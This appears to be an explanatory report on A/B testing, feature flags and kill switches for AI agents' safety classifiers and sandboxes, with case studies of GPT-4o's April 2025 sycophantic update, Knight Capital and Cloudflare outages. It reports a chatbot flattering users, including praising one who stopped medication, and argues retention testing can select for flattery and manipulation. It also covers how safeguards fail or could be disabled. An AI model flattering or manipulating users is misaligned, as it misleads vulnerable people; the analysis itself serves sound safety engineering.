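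Timing can also change how much data reaches the company. When Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones, its call metrics moved even though the change had nothing to do with calls. The new method kept the app awake a few seconds longer, so it had time to send more of its stored records. Kohavi and colleagues found a similar effect at Bing, where code that slightly delayed each click seemed to make people click more. The delay gave the browser time to report the click, and Safari sometimes lost over half of these reports. A permission prompt also makes an agent wait. If the harness sends its records during that pause, the company will receive more incident reports from the arm with prompts, which will make the prompts look dangerous.

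*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that Microsoft will not show a team its results until the test has passed the mismatch check. The rule is sensible, but the check is far too coarse for rare harms. In the earlier example with 236,000 sessions per arm, the company expects about 24 incidents in one arm and 47 in the other. If about half of the incidents in the worse arm destroy their own records, about 24 sessions go missing and the two arms look equally safe. With Microsoft's threshold, the check would flag a mismatch only if the gap were about 2,400 sessions, a hundred times as large.

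Statistical methods can't replace the missing data either. Vermeer's page describes one that assumes the best and then the worst about the missing users. If an arm has 47 known incidents and 1,000 missing sessions, the true number could be anywhere from 47 to 1,047.

Finding the missing sessions is better. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend comparing the records from users' devices with the company's own server records, which are almost complete. An agent's maker can do this if the model runs on the maker's servers, because it knows which sessions began. When the user next starts the harness, it could check whether the last session ended normally and which files that session had changed. If the user never comes back, someone would have to ask them what happened.

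### When one user is in many experiments

Large web companies put each user in many experiments at once. This causes trouble if the experiments interact, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the user also gets another. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives the example of one test that turns the text of an ad red and another that turns its background red. Either change might be fine alone, but users who get both can't read the ad.

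Google solved this by sorting experiments into layers, as Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2010) described in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*. Each setting that an experiment can change belongs to a layer, and a user's query can be in only one experiment per layer. The software includes the layer in the hash, so a user's bucket in one layer is unrelated to their bucket in another. In the ad example, both colour tests would go in the same layer. The text test would use buckets 0 to 499 and the background test would use 500 to 999, so nobody would see red text on a red background. A test of search rankings could go in a different layer and use all 1,000 buckets.

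Statsig's *Layers* describes the same arrangement in the software that OpenAI bought in 2025. By default, each experiment gets its own layer, so two tests of safeguards will overlap unless an engineer puts them in the same layer. Three tests that each need 472,000 sessions can share those sessions if they overlap, but need 1.4 million in total if they are kept apart.

Microsoft later checked how often tests interact, meaning that one test's effect on a metric depends on which arm of another test the user is in. For each of four major products, its analysts picked a day and examined every pair of tests running that day, making hundreds of thousands of comparisons. They found no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, they found interactions in about 1 in 50,000 comparisons, and none of these involved a change that significantly helped one group and significantly harmed the other.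 Microsoft concluded that teams can usually run tests together without worrying about interactions, but acknowledged that its method could have missed small ones.

Two tests that change the same page can interact strongly. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two overlapping tests on a LinkedIn page that leads to paid subscriptions. One changed the wording of an element and the other redesigned the whole layout. When the layout test was analysed alone, the best redesign raised the conversion metric by 26.2%. But that figure was an average across users who saw five different versions of the wording, and the company would keep only one of them. With the original wording, the redesign raised the metric by 48.6%. The redesign and the best new wording together raised it by 96%.

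### Safeguards that back each other up

Microsoft's result probably does not carry over to safeguards. Spotify also finds detectable interactions rare, but its finding is about experiments that change different parts of the product. An agent's classifier and sandbox can both act on the same command, and the sandbox is there partly for commands the classifier misses.

Suppose each of them independently stops 90% of dangerous commands. Of every 1,000 dangerous commands, this many would do harm:

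| | Sandbox on | Sandbox off |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on | 10 | 100 |
| Classifier off | 100 | 1,000 |

For every 1,000 dangerous commands, removing the classifier lets 90 more do harm when the sandbox is on and 900 more when it is off. If the company tests both removals at once on the same users, with even splits, a quarter of them will have neither safeguard, and an average of about 303 commands per 1,000 will do harm. If it puts both tests in one layer, so that each test gets a different half of the users, the average is 55. Microsoft was somewhat reassured to find no effects that reversed direction, but in this example removing either safeguard always increases harm, and overlapping the tests still causes more than five times as much harm as separating them.

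An interaction this strong would be easy to detect, but only after the harm had happened. If one session in 1,000 includes a dangerous command, a test with 472,000 sessions would have about 118 incidents among the quarter of sessions with neither safeguard, and about 1 among the quarter with both.

Layers prevent this harm, but they can also make each safeguard look useless when it is tested alone. Suppose the classifier and the sandbox each stop the same 990 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so careful tests of each would show no benefit. If the company acts on both results and removes both safeguards, all 1,000 commands will do harm. Neither test could have revealed this, because no user ever lacked both. Once the company has dropped one safeguard, it should treat the other as untested.

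Hosseini's method can estimate the effect of one change given a decision about another, but it assumes that neither experiment affects how often users reach the other. That assumption failed in a pair of LinkedIn tests on notifications, where 21% of users in one arm of the first test reached the second, compared with 4% in the other arm. About 4% of the LinkedIn analyses in Hosseini's audit triggered a warning about this problem. The problem would be normal with safeguards that act in sequence, because a command that the classifier blocks never reaches the sandbox.

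### What companies do differently now

Keeping tests apart or running them one after another takes coordination and can slow a company down. Hosseini's tool lets LinkedIn's teams run tests together and study the overlap afterwards, and they have used it for hundreds of analyses. In an audit of about 50, the analysis changed or informed a decision in 80–85% of cases. In one case, two experiments appeared to be harming metrics at the same time, but the tool showed that a platform migration was the main cause, so LinkedIn did not have to shut the experiments down. An agent's developer could use the same kind of analysis if it changed the model halfway through a test of a classifier, since the classifier might work less well with the new model.

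Commercial platforms have built-in checks for mismatched arms. Optimizely now runs its check continuously from the start of a test, so that fewer people are exposed to a faulty experiment. LaunchDarkly's *Sample ratio mismatch* applies the check to guarded rollouts as well as experiments, so it can cover a safeguard that a company releases gradually. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* sets the threshold at 0.001 and warns against waiting for a mismatch to go away, since more data only makes a systematic fault more obvious.

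Google has extended experiments to the machines in its data centres, as InfoQ (2026) reported in June. According to Google Cloud, engineers typically put the new version on 1% of the machines and compare them with another 1%. Every program on a chosen machine gets the change, so the test also measures effects on programs that share the machine. This method would suit a test of safeguards where several agents work on one computer, because an agent with the weaker safeguard could not damage the files of an agent in the other group. It would not help if agents on different computers shared a code repository.

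## GPT-4o in April 2025: an A/B test that favoured a harmful update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. As with the Bing bug that raised revenue by making search results worse, the metrics improved even though the product got worse, but this time the company launched the change.

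Flattery can be dangerous when the user is ill. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects ChatGPT replies that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

### The checks before launch

Much of what outsiders know about the release comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations.

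Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. The company's early view was that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The finished model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
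| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing on sycophancy, because no test covered it |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

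A bad result on the main safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

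### What the A/B test measured

OpenAI says its small A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage. These show whether people like the model or use it, but not whether an answer was true, whether someone acted on it, or how that person was doing a month later. OpenAI has not said how many users were in this test, how long it ran or how large the effects were.

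The ratings had a further weakness, because OpenAI had also used them in training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts the same ratings will then show an improvement. A test has to measure something other than the training signal to detect a mistake in that signal.

OpenAI could have found the flattery in conversations the test had already produced. If excessive praise rose from 10% of replies to 20%, graders who read about 200 replies from each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting rare harms requires far more replies.

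Psychological crises would have been harder to find. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that rate, a test would need about 34,000 users per arm to detect the increase, and somebody would have to check their conversations for those signs. If that version pleased everyone else slightly more, the average rating would still rise.

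### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI mentions usage patterns in its own account but does not say that return rates determined its choice.

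The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning, which is worse than overruling a vague feeling.

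Users in the test liked HH, but many people complained about it immediately after launch. The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. People in a small test also see only their own conversations, and someone told that their business idea is brilliant may believe it. After launch, users could compare replies, and one of them got ChatGPT to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

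Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH can't be to blame for all of these cases, because it was available for less than a week. OpenAI then went back to GG, a version from March, but GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic.

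### Does testing for retention select for flattery?

HH could be a single mistake or an example of what A/B tests tend to favour. Paleka (2025), in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues for the second view. The argument has three steps:

1. AI companies use A/B tests to decide which updates to keep, and the main metrics are probably retention (whether users come back) and engagement.
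2. An update can raise retention by making the model more helpful, but that is hard. It is easier to make the model agree with people, end every answer with another question, avoid admitting ignorance or encourage emotional attachment.
3. If a company keeps only the updates that raise retention, such habits will accumulate even if nobody intends them, much as evolution preserves mutations that help an organism reproduce.

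The first step was partly a guess, but the reporting on HH supports it for ChatGPT. The second is plausible, though selecting for retention also favours usefulness, because people abandon tools that give them bad answers. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

However, people can come back to something that is bad for them. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company can't assume that rising usage means its users are better off.

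Paleka concedes that selection by A/B test is weak, because each proposed update yields only "a single bit of information", whether to keep it or drop it. Paleka did not expect such tests to have played a major role in shaping models by late 2025. Training was probably the larger influence on HH. Millions of ratings can push a model towards flattery during training, while choosing the best of five candidates supplies only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5).

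Weak selection can still add up over many updates. If retention is normally distributed among candidates, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between retention and flattery is 0.3, picking the candidate with the highest retention raises flattery by about 0.35 standard deviations (1.16 × 0.3). After ten rounds, each building on the last winner, the rise is about 3.5 standard deviations. The real drift would be slower, because this calculation assumes that the test measures retention perfectly and that nobody corrects for flattery along the way.

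OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that retention was not its only concern. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. But in October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

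### The test, the metric or the decision?

The argument against the test is that it made OpenAI too confident. OpenAI says it launched HH because of the positive user signals, so without an A/B test the uneasy testers might have prevailed. But the test's finding that users liked HH was probably correct, and OpenAI misread it as a sign that HH was good for them.

OpenAI has since used A/B tests to measure sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early tests on a random sample of replies, in which sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. A similar measurement would very likely have exposed HH. These figures may overstate the improvement, however, because OpenAI had also rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy scores during training. If the A/B tests used the same grader, a model that had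 learned to fool it would have done well in both.

The metric was therefore the main fault, and OpenAI could have avoided it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. But a company will never have a metric for every kind of harm, so it also matters how it responds when experienced people object to a version that scores well. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, as he writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name.

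Expert judgment has a poor record too, as Microsoft found when it tested its own engineers' ideas. If any tester's unease could block an update, OpenAI would lose many good ones. But a warning can justify a pause even when it is probably wrong. If such warnings are right one time in five, pausing to investigate is worthwhile when a bad launch does more than four times as much harm as a needless delay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and reading a few hundred replies might have delayed the launch by a day or two.

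### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. It planned to let users try some updates early in an opt-in "alpha" phase.

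OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. On its offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work, done with more than 170 mental health experts, cut inadequate responses by 65–80%.

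Outsiders still can't tell whether a bad score would stop a launch. In July 2025, writers at Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an April 2026 audit of chatbots, found little clarity about how they behave across hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few reports by the companies.

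There is even less evidence of the alpha phase. A list of "alpha models" appeared briefly in ChatGPT in September 2025, and TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT Agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* described the release as apparently accidental. The list suggests that OpenAI was testing unreleased models, which is different from inviting users to volunteer.

There is more public evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promise to announce small changes. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* describes several announced adjustments to the default model in 2026, including one meant to produce fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers.

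More may come out through the courts. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user retention and sycophancy (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*). Eight states sued the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has ruled on these allegations.

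### From a chatbot to an agent

GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a chatbot, and the harm came from what people read and believed. An agent can also do harm without persuading anyone, for example by deleting a file. Some of that harm is easier to measure because it leaves a clearer trace than a delusion does, so a company has less excuse for testing an agent on user satisfaction alone.

The temptation to do so is much the same. A permission prompt interrupts people, as disagreement does, and they may well prefer an agent with fewer prompts. Paleka reports that OpenAI tracks hourly retention to check for faults in its coding agent, Codex, and that Claude Code often asks users to rate its work from 1 to 3. Such figures help to find a broken update, but they barely reflect rare damage. Suppose that removing a prompt raises the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 51%, but one extra user in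 10,000 loses their files and never comes back. Among 10,000 users, about 100 more return because of the change and one leaves, so retention improves.

An agent can also flatter its user in ways that affect safety. If a developer says a database is only a test copy, an agent trained on ratings might learn to agree and delete it when it should have checked first. OpenAI's reviewers had treated flattery as a matter of personality, outside the tests that could block a launch. A company could make the same mistake with an agent's clarifying questions and remove them because they annoy users.

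Rolling back an update helps less when the model is an agent. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring an old permission check does not recover files that an agent deleted in the meantime. The old version may also have faults, as GG did. An A/B test usually compares a new version only with the current one, so small declines in safety can accumulate unnoticed. If each of five successive updates makes harm 10% more common and still passes its guardrail, harm ends up 61% more common than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A company can guard against this by also comparing each update with a fixed older version, on prepared tasks that put no user's files at risk.

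## Flags and stale settings in software failures

Every experiment described so far depends on a flag doing what the company set it to do. In some well-documented software failures, a flag or similar remote setting started code that nobody meant to run, or spread a mistake to every machine within seconds. These failures matter even to a company that never experiments on safeguards, because its kill switches and staged rollouts also rely on flags and remote settings.

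### A reused flag at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after giving an old flag a new purpose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the sequence:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, part of the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. Knight left the code on its servers.
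2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It reused Power Peg's flag to switch on the new code, and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no procedure required a second person to check.
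5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. The loss came to roughly $10 million a minute.

Rolling back code is safe only if somebody also rolls back the flag. Knight's first attempt at a fix made things worse because engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but orders still arrived with the flag set. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

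From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up on a monitoring tool, but the tool could not stop the orders. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

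An agent's maker is more exposed than Knight was in one respect. Knight owned all eight servers, but a harness often runs on users' own machines, and some of them will always have an old version. If the maker reuses a flag's name, every outdated installation could run the old code tied to that name, as Knight's eighth server did.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 it had what it called its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file listing the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. The file is a remote setting rather than a feature flag, and Cloudflare regenerates it every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

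A change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled a file used by its bot-detection software with duplicate rows. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare's newer proxy software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real people.

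Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack. They restored most traffic in about three hours by sending out an older file.

Cloudflare's planned remedies included more global kill switches, and less than three weeks later an existing kill switch triggered another outage. On 5 December, engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability in websites built with React, a popular programming toolkit (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch. That command went through a separate configuration system, which sent changes to every server within seconds instead of rolling them out gradually.

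Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then crashed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, sites that account for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system designed to improve reliability caused the failure. Kill switches are prone to this because engineers use them rarely and in a hurry. An agent's maker might test a kill switch on the tool that edits files but never on the tool that starts subagents, which, like an "execute" rule, sets off further work elsewhere.

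### A missing flag at Google Cloud

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is evidence in favour of flags. Ventrata, whose checkout pages were affected, reprinted Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google had added a new check to the software that decides whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within quota. It released the code region by region without trouble, but only because no policy used the check yet. Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region.

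Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code included an off switch, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out after 40. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many programs restarted together that they overloaded the database.

Google says that a feature flag would have let it turn on the check for internal projects first and catch the fault in staging. That is plausible, but if the internal projects' policies had all been complete, the check would have passed there, and a policy with blank fields could still have crashed every region later. Google also promised to copy such data in stages, which would have helped in either case.

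Flags may also introduce defects. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) found that open-source projects had more defects after they adopted flags. The flags may not be the cause, since a project may adopt them while it is growing, and growth could also add defects.

### Fifty flags

Fifty on/off flags have 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible combinations of settings. Most flags have the same value for nearly everyone, so users encounter only a tiny fraction of these combinations. But if 20 of the flags are in independent tests that each split users evenly, those 20 alone have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A million users would be spread over about 645,000 of them, and the company will have tested almost none.

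This would not matter if flags never affected one another, and some engineers advise testing as though they don't. Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, report the opposite from their own work. Office has about 12,000 active flags. Using a week of logs, they found 593 pairs in which the value of one flag probably determines whether the software reads the other at all. When they compared a sample with the source code, about 90% of such pairs were real. In five open-source projects, *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* found that 7% of flags interacted with another flag. (Microsoft's finding that A/B tests rarely interact concerned their measured effects on users, not the paths that the code takes.)

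Testing every combination is impossible, but testing every pair is surprisingly cheap. According to a formula in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, nine configurations are enough to try every pair among as many as 56 on/off flags in all four of its settings. Every flag is off in the first configuration and on in five of the other eight, with a different five for each flag. For any two flags:

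- both are off in the first configuration
- both are on in at least two others, because two sets of five can't fit into eight without overlapping
- each is on at least once while the other is off, because the two sets differ

Testing pairs of factors covers a large share of the faults that people find. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six. Two of the failures above fit this pattern. Cloudflare's needed a kill switch and an "execute" rule, and Knight's needed a flag set to "yes" and a server with old code. But testing pairs would have caught them only if engineers had varied the type of rule and the version of the code as well as the flags.

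Agents are harder to test because a model can act differently each time it gets the same task. If a bad combination causes trouble in 5% of runs, a company needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the trouble at least once. Testing nine configurations that thoroughly takes 531 runs on prepared tasks, which is still feasible.

### How a setting goes stale

A harness usually fetches a setting from the server once, stores a copy (a cache) and reads the copy, because fetching the setting every time would be slow and would stop the agent whenever the connection failed. When the company changes the value on the server, its dashboard shows the new value, but the agent acts on the old one until the harness fetches again.

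A changed setting can take a long time to reach running software. According to Anthropic's *server managed settings*, Claude Code receives changes that an organisation's administrator makes to its developers' settings at its next start or at an hourly check. A session left open for weeks can still be out of date, according to Anthropic's *managed settings*. An administrator can stop an outdated version of the program from starting, but this does not end sessions already running.

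Suppose a company uses a classifier to review an agent's commands. At 10:00 the company discovers that the classifier approves some deletions it should block, and as a result one command in 10,000 does harm. The company pulls the classifier's kill switch, which makes the harness ask the user instead. At that moment 1,000 sessions are open, and each will run two commands a minute until 17:00.

| When the harness rereads the flag | Commands the faulty classifier still reviews | Harmful commands it approves |
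|---|---|---|
| Only when a session starts | 840,000 | 84 |
| Every hour | About 60,000 | 6 |
| Before every command | At most 1,000 | 0.1 |

New sessions behave correctly in all three cases, so an engineer who tests the switch by starting a new session will think it has worked. Even where the switch takes effect, users may still approve some of the same deletions.

Rereading the flag does not help if an old copy survives somewhere else. In a talk for AI Engineer, Gupta gives the example of a gateway that stores the model's past responses to save money and can return one written under the old setting. Knight had a similar problem with old data after a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011. The test used made-up data, and one desk was still using that data to quote prices when trading began on Monday. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million and found that Knight still had no way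 to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

Stale values also weaken experiments. If 20% of the sessions in an arm still use the old safeguard, a change that doubles harm appears to raise it by only 80%, and the company needs about 46% more sessions to detect the increase. The harness should therefore record the value it used for each action, not the one the server assigned.

Frequent refreshing also spreads bad values as fast as good ones. A short delay before full rollout can be a sensible compromise. If the company in the example sent its kill switch to 1% of sessions five minutes before the rest, the faulty classifier would review about 10,000 more commands and approve one additional harmful command. On 5 December, Cloudflare's automated alerts fired within about three minutes, so a similar pause would probably have confined the outage to a small part of its network.

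### Failing open and failing closed

Cloudflare's November outage included examples of both kinds of failure. Its Access product, which checks people's identity before they can reach an organisation's applications, failed closed. For more than an hour and a half, most people could not log in, but none of the failed attempts reached an application. The email filter came closer to failing open. It kept delivering mail, but caught less spam because it had lost one source of information about senders. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers from this.

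Google and Cloudflare both responded to their outages by promising to fail open more often. Google said that its software should still serve requests when one of its checks fails. Cloudflare plans to fall back on a known good configuration or let traffic through without a score, and will probably let customers of some services choose whether to fail open or closed. Failing open is reasonable for web traffic because one unscored request seldom does lasting damage, while refusing every request takes down the site.

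For an agent, the choice is closer. Suppose the classifier is unavailable for 25 minutes, again with 1,000 open sessions and two commands a minute in each. If the harness fails closed, developers lose up to 417 hours of work. If it fails open, 50,000 commands go unreviewed. If the classifier would normally have stopped one harmful command in 10,000, five get through. Failing closed is the better choice only if the average harmful command does more damage than the loss of about 83 hours of work. Losing a draft would do less damage than that, but deleting a customer database could do far more.

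It therefore makes sense to choose between failing open and failing closed based on the type of action. Reading a file, or editing one that has a backup, can go ahead without the classifier, but a command that nobody can undo should wait or go to the user. The calculation also depends on the classifier failing by accident. If an attacker can make it unavailable, the harmful commands will arrive during the outage, which strengthens the case for failing closed.

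### Fixing, refreshing and defaulting

A harness can fix each experimental value when a session starts. The user then has the same safeguards throughout, and each incident belongs to one arm, but a kill switch can take hours to reach a running session. The company can avoid most of this delay by fixing the arm but still checking the kill switch before every command. It could also let safeguards tighten but not loosen during a session, because the user may be relying on the protections they started with. That rule is hard to apply when the company replaces one safeguard with another and it isn't clear which is stricter.

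A forced refresh makes the harness fetch current values before it starts. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes such an option for administrators of Claude Code. By default, the program starts without waiting for the organisation's settings, but with the option on, it exits if it cannot fetch them. The option does not affect sessions already running, and if the settings server fails, nobody using the option can start a new session. When the server recovers, thousands of harnesses may contact it at once and overload it, as happened at Google. Each harness should wait a random time before retrying, and wait longer after each failure.

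Built-in defaults matter when no value arrives. In *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), 17 of 20 companies surveyed said they set default values for their flags. Google now promises that new features in critical software will be off by default, but the same rule is dangerous for a safeguard. If a flag is called "enable classifier" and a missing value counts as "off", a failed fetch removes the protection. If the flag is called "disable classifier" instead, the same failure leaves the protection in place. Software can also fall back on the last value that worked, and Cloudflare ended its November outage by restoring an old file. In the kill-switch example, however, falling back this way would keep the faulty classifier in use.

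### Separating flags and removing them

Two safeguards' flags can be made mutually exclusive by testing them in one layer, as Google does with experiments that might clash. This can't work for every flag. If 50 experiments split a million sessions a day evenly, each would get 20,000, and a test that needs 472,000 sessions would take more than three weeks. Layers also keep experiments apart only from each other, so a user in one test can still be affected by a rollout or a kill switch.

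Removing old flags reduces the number of combinations for everyone, but companies struggle to keep up. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags in two large open-source programs. By August 2025, Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, had 155 active flags, and GitLab, a platform for software development, had 403. GitLab's developers had removed 88% of the flags they had ever added, but they added so many that the total still rose. Half of the flags lasted at least 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, which is about six releases for both. Thirty-three active flags had already lasted longer than any flag removed from the same project.

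Tërnava discusses two remedies: writing an expiry date into each flag's definition, and requiring developers to remove one flag before they add another. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so either rule might have saved Knight, provided developers had deleted the old code along with the flag.

If a safeguard's flag simply turns off on its expiry date, the protection may vanish without anyone noticing. It is safer for the date to block the next release until an engineer decides what to do. Kill switches should not expire. Gupta advises practising with them regularly, because a later change may break a switch that worked when it was built. Cloudflare's experience suggests that the drills should cover every type of rule or tool that the switch might have to stop.

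### Taking safeguards off the experiment system

The most thorough remedy is to keep safeguards out of the experiment system, so that everyone on the same version of the harness has the same protections. Users and administrators could then use the version number to find out which protections they have. This would also limit who can change a safeguard. In *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*, a talk about advertising at Meta, Lees and Martin Montull (2025) describe thousands of engineers running thousands of experiments at once, and cite a proverb that no one takes responsibility for what everyone shares.

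Meta responded by making its experiment system safer. It tests each change offline, tries it on a small scale, isolates it by region, expands it gradually with health checks and keeps a "big red button" for emergencies. A company that moves its safeguards to another system has to rebuild these protections there. Cloudflare's December outage began in a system that lacked them, while the change made through its gradual deployment system did no harm. If a company stops using flags for its safeguards entirely, it can't quickly turn off a faulty classifier, and each new classifier will reach everyone at once.

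It is reasonable to give safeguards their own flags, use those flags only for staged rollouts and kill switches, and require a second person to approve each change. Other experiments can still affect a safeguard indirectly. If an agent running a new model in a test proposes twice as many dangerous commands, and the classifier stops the same share as before, twice as many will get through, even though nobody changed the classifier's settings.

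## What incident reports and release notes show about coding agents

Coding agents have had the same kinds of fault as Knight's servers and Cloudflare's network. The public evidence comes from postmortems, release notes and users' reports on forums. Most of it concerns Claude Code, for which Anthropic publishes long release notes, so the amount of evidence does not show that Claude Code has more faults than its rivals.

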